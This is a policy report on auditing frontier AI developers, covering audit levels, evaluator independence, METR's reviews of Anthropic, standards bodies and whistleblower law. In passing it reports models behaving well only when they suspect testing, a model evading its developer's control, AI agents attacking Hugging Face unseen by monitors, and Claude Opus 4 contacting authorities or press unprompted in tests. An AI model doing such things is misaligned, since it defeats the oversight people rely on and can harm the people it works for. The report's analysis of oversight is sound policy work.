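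| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; compute records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
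| AAL-3, high | Everything inside every model; all relevant staff and decisions; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the chips; short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. At the time of writing, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

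At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They can miss abilities that only a skilled tester would bring out, and they cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe. AAL-2 auditors gather more evidence themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare written policy with how staff made decisions. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results. But AAL-2 auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

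These two levels suit a careless developer, whose mistakes even a light review can catch. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also found that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

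If the developer is opportunistic, it matters a great deal who chooses which systems are audited. Suppose a developer runs 20 AI systems and neglects its safety rules on four of them. Auditors who pick five systems at random have a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. If the developer picks the five, the chance may be zero. AAL-3 largely solves this problem by letting auditors examine any system, process or decision.

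An AAL-1 audit of a yielding developer in March is weak evidence of how it will behave in September, because by then a rival may have released a better model and the company may have dropped the rule that the auditors checked. AAL-3 auditors stay for years and review important decisions as the company makes them, so they could notice a promise weakening before the company broke it. This helps only if the company cannot end the audit when it becomes inconvenient.

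Deceptive developers are the hardest to audit. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, including large undeclared training runs, if the auditors have reliable compute accounts. It cannot detect concealment by a company that has corrupted the monitoring equipment or colluded with others. AAL-4 is the only level designed for a developer that cheats whenever it can. Its methods include destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared compute. A funder that suspects serious deception cannot yet buy a suitable audit, but it can pay for trials of the higher levels. Meanwhile, it has to rely more on evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

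### What makes an evaluator independent

An auditor with excellent access may still write what the client wants to read. The risk depends a good deal on who picks the auditor, who pays, who can end the access and who controls publication.

The best evidence on the first two comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have an outside audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the existing arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, these auditors also earned more if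 their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants differed from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

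Gujarat's audits were already compulsory, so a legal duty had not been enough to produce honest reports, which matters for anyone drafting an AI audit law. The trial is a limited guide, though, because it changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, and without one they might have ignored a truthful report.

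AI audits also differ from smoke tests because experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, whereas an engineer can measure particles against a legal limit. Random assignment is harder too, because it requires a pool of auditors who could do one another's work, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Central payment doesn't require such a pool, and back-checks need only a second competent team, which could repeat some of the first team's tests.

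Back-checks need a penalty large enough to deter false reports. An auditor tempted to please a client can weigh the business it would keep against what it would lose if caught. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false report, the loss must be more than five times the gain. For a client worth $500,000, the loss must exceed $2.5 million, which an auditor might face if losing its accreditation meant losing all its other clients.

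*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. It recommends a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

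Evaluators who work unpaid have no fee to protect, but they still have other reasons to favor the developer. METR was not paid to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, yet it still needed Anthropic's agreement to get access to the next model.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has missed is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and security would probably limit much of the harm from remaining problems. Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which the report names as a limitation because a model might behave well only during tests.

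Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

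METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Its conclusion might therefore no longer hold as soon as a more capable model arrived.

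The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, without any way of knowing it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. Still, even a short review by outsiders with access to private material can reveal weaknesses that the public evidence doesn't show.

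The reviewers still depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. They could find weak reasoning and unflattering examples because the company had left both in the document. A review like this would probably miss a deceptive developer's removal of such examples from the internal version as well as the public one. Anthropic showed METR worse evidence than it published, which is some sign that it was not doing this.

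### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the idea regardless of what its rivals did.

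METR employees moved into Anthropic in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of them and that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic supplied equipment and desks, and it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the testing group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

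The main reason to place evaluators inside a developer is to give them information that outsiders can't get. A developer cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Inside evaluators can read that material and tell the public what they concluded. They can also notice things that nobody would put in a report, such as a test that staff keep postponing. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

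*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answered no a month before the arrangement began. It objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that they are too close to the people they would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. SE Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw. The most important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

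The comparison with banking is weakest on that last point. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, and they can legally demand documents, whereas METR relies on Anthropic's consent. The arrangement should still work well with a careless developer, and it could provide warning of a yielding one, since a company that suddenly removed its evaluators would attract attention. It is less useful against an opportunistic company, which could keep the evaluators only as long as they found nothing expensive to fix.

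Six people can do a limited amount of work, but adding more seems easier than fixing the legal position. Social ties are harder to avoid, because the people best able to examine frontier models often come from the same small profession as those who build them. Using evaluators from different organisations, with different funders, would help. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluation requires expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

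Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on much more private data than the October review. The speedup matters because faster research leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous development. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public account from August with its private one. Publicly, the company wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

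METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have made that judgement properly from the public version of the risk report.

Readers cannot fully check METR's judgement either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

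These terms are better than the right to edit that Anthropic had in September. But they still let the company decide which facts the public sees, and a less scrupulous developer could claim commercial secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. One remedy is for a public body to receive the unredacted report and rule on disputed passages. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an oversight body receive such reports at AAL-3 and above.

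### Who should set the standards

If private organisations are to audit developers, somebody has to decide who is competent and what counts as a proper audit. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit for AI, an "auditor of auditors". The nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

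Developers could also set standards through an industry body. Their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, already publishes guidance. An industry body has engineers who know how the newest models work, and it can revise a test in weeks, while a government agency might take years. It would also spare a careful company from negotiating new terms with every evaluator. But the companies would be setting the standards they have to meet. An opportunistic developer would press for the lowest standard that sounded respectable, and a body that depends on its members' fees would find it awkward to fail one of them. Government approval of the standards and public appointment of the board would reduce this danger but slow the work.

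*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem for standard-setters of either kind. Audits work when a company makes a definite claim that an outsider can confirm or refute, such as how much cash it holds. AI companies make few such standardised claims about risk. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra thinks third-party checks are valuable but fears that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She wants companies to publish much more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it.

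That is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe, but it has less force against narrower audits. An auditor can check the factual question of whether a company ran the promised test on the model it released, and did so before release. A funder needs those facts to establish a breach. A standards body could begin with record-keeping, access and conflicts of interest, where other industries have long experience, and leave the measurement of loss of control to researchers for now. If it set a standard test for loss of control too early, it might lock in a poor one for years, and companies would learn to pass it.

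### What audits cost a reliable developer

A reliable developer gains least from an audit but still has to undergo it. The fee is small by industry standards. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be about 0.7% of the $144 million assumed earlier for a 60-day training run. Leaks, staff time and delays may cost the developer much more.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how the risk of leaks grows with access. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns little about how the company built it. One who also sees the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word may work out its size and some of its design. An evaluator with full access could study the filters that block dangerous requests, and a dishonest one could use an unfiltered version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators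 who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

These risks are serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Other industries protect comparable secrets with temporary accounts, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and rooms that documents never leave. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets evaluators and the company keep their secrets from each other during a test, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

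Independent evaluation takes staff time that developers can't quickly add by spending more, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often also the ones making the models safer. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison officer and standard terms. This should help a large company more than a small one, where only one person may understand a given system.

Delay is probably the most expensive item. Companies often give evaluators days when they need weeks. Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe the more generous arrangements as lasting over 20 business days. Extra time lets evaluators repeat tests and correct errors, which reduces the chance of missing a danger. It also reduces false alarms, so a reliable developer benefits from waiting too.

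Much of the delay comes from leaving all the evaluation until just before a release. Security practices and lines of responsibility change slowly, so auditors can examine them once or twice a year without holding up a product. Automated monitoring can track changes in settings. That leaves only the new model's abilities and safeguards to test before launch, and evaluators could start on early versions during training. A few weeks' wait seems reasonable for the most capable models because it makes evaluators much less likely to miss something, but it would be hard to justify for every minor update.

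### Audits by permission and by right

The arrangement at Anthropic is about as good as any audit done with a developer's permission has been so far, so it is a fair baseline for audits that evaluators have a right to conduct. The right-hand column describes what a law or binding contract would have to settle.

| Question | Audit by permission: METR at Anthropic | Audit by right: terms to secure |
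|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | Mostly Anthropic, with some tests by METR | Developer and auditor, with the auditor choosing the samples |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | The law or contract, which lists systems, records and staff |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic | A legislature or court; under a contract, nobody before the agreed date |
| Who acts on the result? | Anthropic | A regulator that receives the unredacted report |
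| Who pays? | METR worked unpaid in September 2026 | A public budget or compulsory levy, through a central fund |

Anthropic controls three of the five answers in the middle column and much of a fourth. This matters little while the company wants to be examined. If that changed, the public would be left with whatever METR had already published and perhaps a parting warning from METR.

Vague wording can also weaken a right of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not spell out what this means in practice, and they set out three possible levels, from asking the model questions to examining all its internal workings. A reliable developer would choose a level that suited the risk, but an opportunistic one would choose the level with the least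 access. A better rule would set the minimum access and number of days for each class of model, and let an agency update these minimums.

Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would give evaluators such rights, but a funder does not always have to wait for a statute. A government department that buys AI services can make an audit a condition of the contract, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. An insurer can do the same before it agrees to cover a developer. The best time to ask for these terms is while the developer still wants the deal. This is weaker than a law because the developer can refuse to sign, but once it signs, it cannot turn the auditors away without breaking a contract that someone else can enforce.

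## Setting up whistleblower channels

Even an auditor with a legal right of access has to know which records to ask for. Employees often know, because they wrote the records or saw a manager decide not to keep any. A whistleblower channel lets them pass that knowledge to someone who can use it.

### What only insiders can tell

Suppose again that a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. Compute records can show that the company trained a model, and an evaluator can test the finished product. But an employee could report that a manager cancelled the company's own test to meet a launch date and that two colleagues objected in writing, which neither the records nor the evaluator's test would reveal.

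This knowledge helps distinguish a careless company from an opportunistic one, since the difference lies partly in what managers knew and intended. Weeks before a yielding developer publishes a new policy, its staff may hear that it plans to drop a promise. With a deceptive developer, an employee may be the only source, because someone on staff has to schedule the hidden training run or put the false result in the auditors' file.

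But most employees see only part of a company's work and can misread what they see. A test that looks skipped to one team may be on another team's schedule. A report is most useful when an inspector can check it against logs and documents, and those records are easier to search when an employee has said where to look.

### The path of a report

An employee has to recognise a breach before reporting it. Companies restrict who can see test results, often for good security reasons, so fewer people could notice a false one. Vague promises also make breaches harder to recognise, since nobody can say for certain that a company has failed to take "appropriate" precautions.

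The employee then has to decide whom to tell, and usually has a lot to lose. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), but the law had offered him little protection.

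Even where the law forbids retaliation, an employer and employee may disagree about the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees know this.

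Officials who receive a whistleblower's report must be able to understand it, test whether it is true, and decide what to do. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* gives the example of a report that a model has evaded its developer's control. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert, which is a start, but one expert could not investigate several developers at once. Someone also needs the authority to demand records from the company.

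A failure at any step stops the report. If each of the five steps (noticing, choosing a channel, staying protected, reaching a competent reader and getting an investigation) worked 70% of the time, only about 17% of the breaches that insiders could expose would lead to an investigation. Perfect legal protection would raise that to 24%. A funder should therefore find the weakest step before paying to improve any. In the United States, the weakest step may well be getting the report to an official who is competent to assess it.

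### Four channels and who controls them

An employee can use a company hotline, a government channel, a legal-support group or the press. The table applies the five questions about control to each.

| Channel | Evidence | Access | Can end it | Acts on the result | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Employee | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Government channel | Employee | Law | Legislature or agency | Agency, if it has the power | Public budget |
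| Legal-support group | Employee | The group | The group or its donors | Nobody directly | Donors |
| Press or social media | Employee | Editor or platform | Editor or platform | Legislators, customers or nobody | News organisation or employee |

In every row, the employee's knowledge comes from a job that the developer controls. Even if the developer has no influence over the channel, it can limit what the employee sees or dismiss them.

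A company hotline is the quickest way to correct a careless developer, and it keeps confidential information inside the company. But if the developer is opportunistic, managers may mainly learn from a report who has noticed the problem. Even an anonymous reporter can be easy to identify when only a few people knew about the test being reported.

Only government channels can lead directly to a compulsory investigation. They are less reliable if the government is pressing the company to drop a promise, which is a reason to fund alternatives that don't depend on the government. Legal-support groups can tell employees which laws protect them before they reveal anything to an employer or official. These groups cannot compel a developer to do anything, but a foundation can fund one without any developer's permission.

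An employee who publicly warns about the direction of an industry can move politicians. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter that received more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify. But proving that a company broke a specific promise takes documents, and an employee who gives those to a reporter may be breaking a contract.

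### What the law covers

California's SB 53 has the most specific American protections now in force. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, and a large developer violates the law if it disregards its published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this lets employees correct a company's public account for the first time, though only by reporting to the authorities.

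When a danger breaks no law, the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody knows yet whether a court would include a security engineer. The law does not protect contractors at all, although developers often hire them to attack models and run safety tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of the narrowing to late amendments.

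The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. As LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not seem to count. A cyberattack in which a person directed the model would not seem to count either, whatever its size. An engineer who finds a worrying test result can rarely estimate casualties that precisely, and may decide to say nothing.

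SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the whistleblower every month. Directors and officers must receive the reports at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that a report does not go to any officer or director it accuses. But LawAI found no explicit ban on trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and no requirement that the attorney general keep a whistleblower's name confidential. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, especially since the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

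The European Union's rules go further in some respects. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public if official channels fail to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if the United States has no expert office of its own, but someone who lost a job in San Francisco could not count on an American court to apply European employment protections. The directive also mostly concerns breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a new danger that no rule addresses.

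In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect anyone covered who reasonably believes they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They say a later version of the bill added contractors, whereas the National Whistleblower Center says the bill itself covers them.

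Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the bill's remedies as reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and says no employment contract could waive them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that the bill already compares well with best practice, but asks Congress to strengthen it.

In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill in the committee that had received it thirteen months earlier. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither was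 yet law, so a funder should not count on federal protection.

### What companies promise their staff

Companies can offer more than the law requires. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, giving each item a score out of 10. It drew the items from international standards and the EU directive, and added some about AI. It gave a zero when it had no information on an item.

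| Company | Overall | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Running and checking the system | AI safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
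| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading companies have different weaknesses. Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, but zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI had that channel and was the only company to earn points for acknowledging reports within a week. But it scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google each scored 10.

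None of the nine companies earned a point for checking on whistleblowers for a year after an investigation, or for having an outsider certify its whistleblowing system. Without such checks, a funder cannot tell whether employees use a hotline or whether anyone acts on what they report. Companies could, at little cost, publish the number of reports they receive and the outcomes, as Microsoft and Volkswagen already do.

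A company with a good policy can also pressure people to keep quiet. Meta's policy score was reasonable, but the company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's AI staff can see what happened to her, even though her book is not a report about AI safety.

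### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside evaluation, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

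The researchers deny doing anything outside their jobs. Korbak had been a contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

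*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of their account. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, whose job is helping AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails.

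The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that handles dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and the three people OpenAI dismissed could have broken those rules in different ways. But OpenAI has not said what any of them disclosed, so nobody outside the company can check whether the breach was serious or whether it would have dismissed someone else for the same thing. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) makes the wider point that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

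The case also shows a gap in the law. California protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is a private organisation, so a conversation with it would probably not qualify, even if it concerned a serious danger. An employee may therefore take a risk by speaking frankly to an evaluator that they would avoid by calling the attorney general. This weakens outside evaluation, because evaluators rely on staff for information that isn't in the documents. A contract or law that gives evaluators access should also protect employees who answer their questions, and specify in advance what employees may not share.

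The researchers fear that their departure has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, OpenAI itself has also lost some early warning of safety problems, whatever its reasons for dismissing the researchers.

### Evidence from finance

AI whistleblowing is too recent to have much of a record, but economists have studied corporate fraud for decades. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also exposed more cases than the SEC.

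Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. This applies most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere, though the industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed after exposing fraud.

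Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblower tips led to nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the figure counts only fraud that somebody caught.

A later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It compared former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. When the firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. The fraction may be different for AI, which has few developers and intense press interest. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to treat the known breaches as the full number, particularly since company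 accounts follow legal standards and most AI commitments do not.

Congress created a reward programme at the SEC in 2010. A tip that leads to penalties above $1 million earns the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The rewards come from penalties, so the programme costs taxpayers little beyond its staff.

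An AI programme could not simply copy this, because breaking a voluntary commitment usually carries no penalty to pay a reward from. Even under SB 53, 30% of the highest penalty for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A government or foundation could instead set up a fund to replace whistleblowers' lost income. It would also pay people who report a danger before it has done measurable harm.

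### False reports and dangerous leaks

Rewards and easy channels also attract bad reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year. Many of the other tips may have been honest, but staff still had to read them. An AI regulator would get fewer tips, but each might take one of its few experts weeks to check.

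Sincere reports can be wrong. Suppose one report in five describes a real breach, and a quick check passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. About 53% of the reports that pass would then be real, which justifies a confidential investigation but not a public accusation or a halt. The reasonable-belief standard in both California's law and the federal bill suits this uncertainty, because it protects an employee who makes an honest mistake without requiring the regulator to agree. One drawback of the channel is that even a reliable developer would spend time answering mistaken claims.

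A whistleblower's documents could also do harm if they leaked. A document showing that a model failed a biological-weapons test might include the answers that made it fail, and a description of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a related trade-off between protecting employees who reveal meaningful information and protecting legitimate trade secrets.

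Most reports can leave out dangerous information. To establish that a company skipped a test, a regulator needs the date, the model's name and the decision to release it, but not the model's dangerous answers. The employee can say where the sensitive file is, and a cleared inspector can read it on site. A government channel that can receive secrets safely also makes employees less likely to turn to the press. If officials ignore the reports, however, some employees will conclude that only publication works and see Coxon's 100 million views as confirmation.

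### When fewer people see the work

A channel depends on somebody having witnessed the breach. Suppose 20 employees know about a skipped test and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 ≈ 88%

If 20 people know about misconduct and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know, that chance falls to 27%. Fear can also lower it. A well-publicised dismissal can frighten all 20 witnesses at once, and halving each person's chance of speaking reduces the chance that anyone does from 88% to 64%.

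Employees may already be seeing less of what they would need to report. OpenAI's monitoring missed what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face, so employees couldn't have reported it. Developers are also using AI for more of their own research, so a safety test that once took a team several weeks may soon involve only one person, who approves it.

AI models might report breaches themselves. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it was given evidence of serious wrongdoing by a fictional company and told to act boldly. But models can misjudge evidence, and enough mistaken accusations would overwhelm any regulator. A deceptive developer could also train its models not to report, or deny them access to email. Relying on AI reports instead of human witnesses would be unwise.

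A more dependable approach is to keep people involved at the points where a breach would matter. A law or contract could require two named employees to sign off on each safety test and each decision to release a model, and could protect both if they refuse. It could also require the company to keep a log of its AI agents' actions that staff outside the project can read and managers cannot alter. These rules place little burden on a developer that keeps its word, and they are easiest to introduce while people still do enough of the work to know what the log should contain.

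## Giving someone the power to act on a breach

Auditors and employees can establish that a company has broken a promise, but they cannot make it fix the problem. Researchers can partly check how often companies respond anyway, because many evaluations are public. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models. Government institutes, academics and evaluation groups had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

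The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers judged 211 of these to be adverse results about a named model or developer that could indicate a serious hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They counted a company as having responded to a finding only if it publicly described a specific fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

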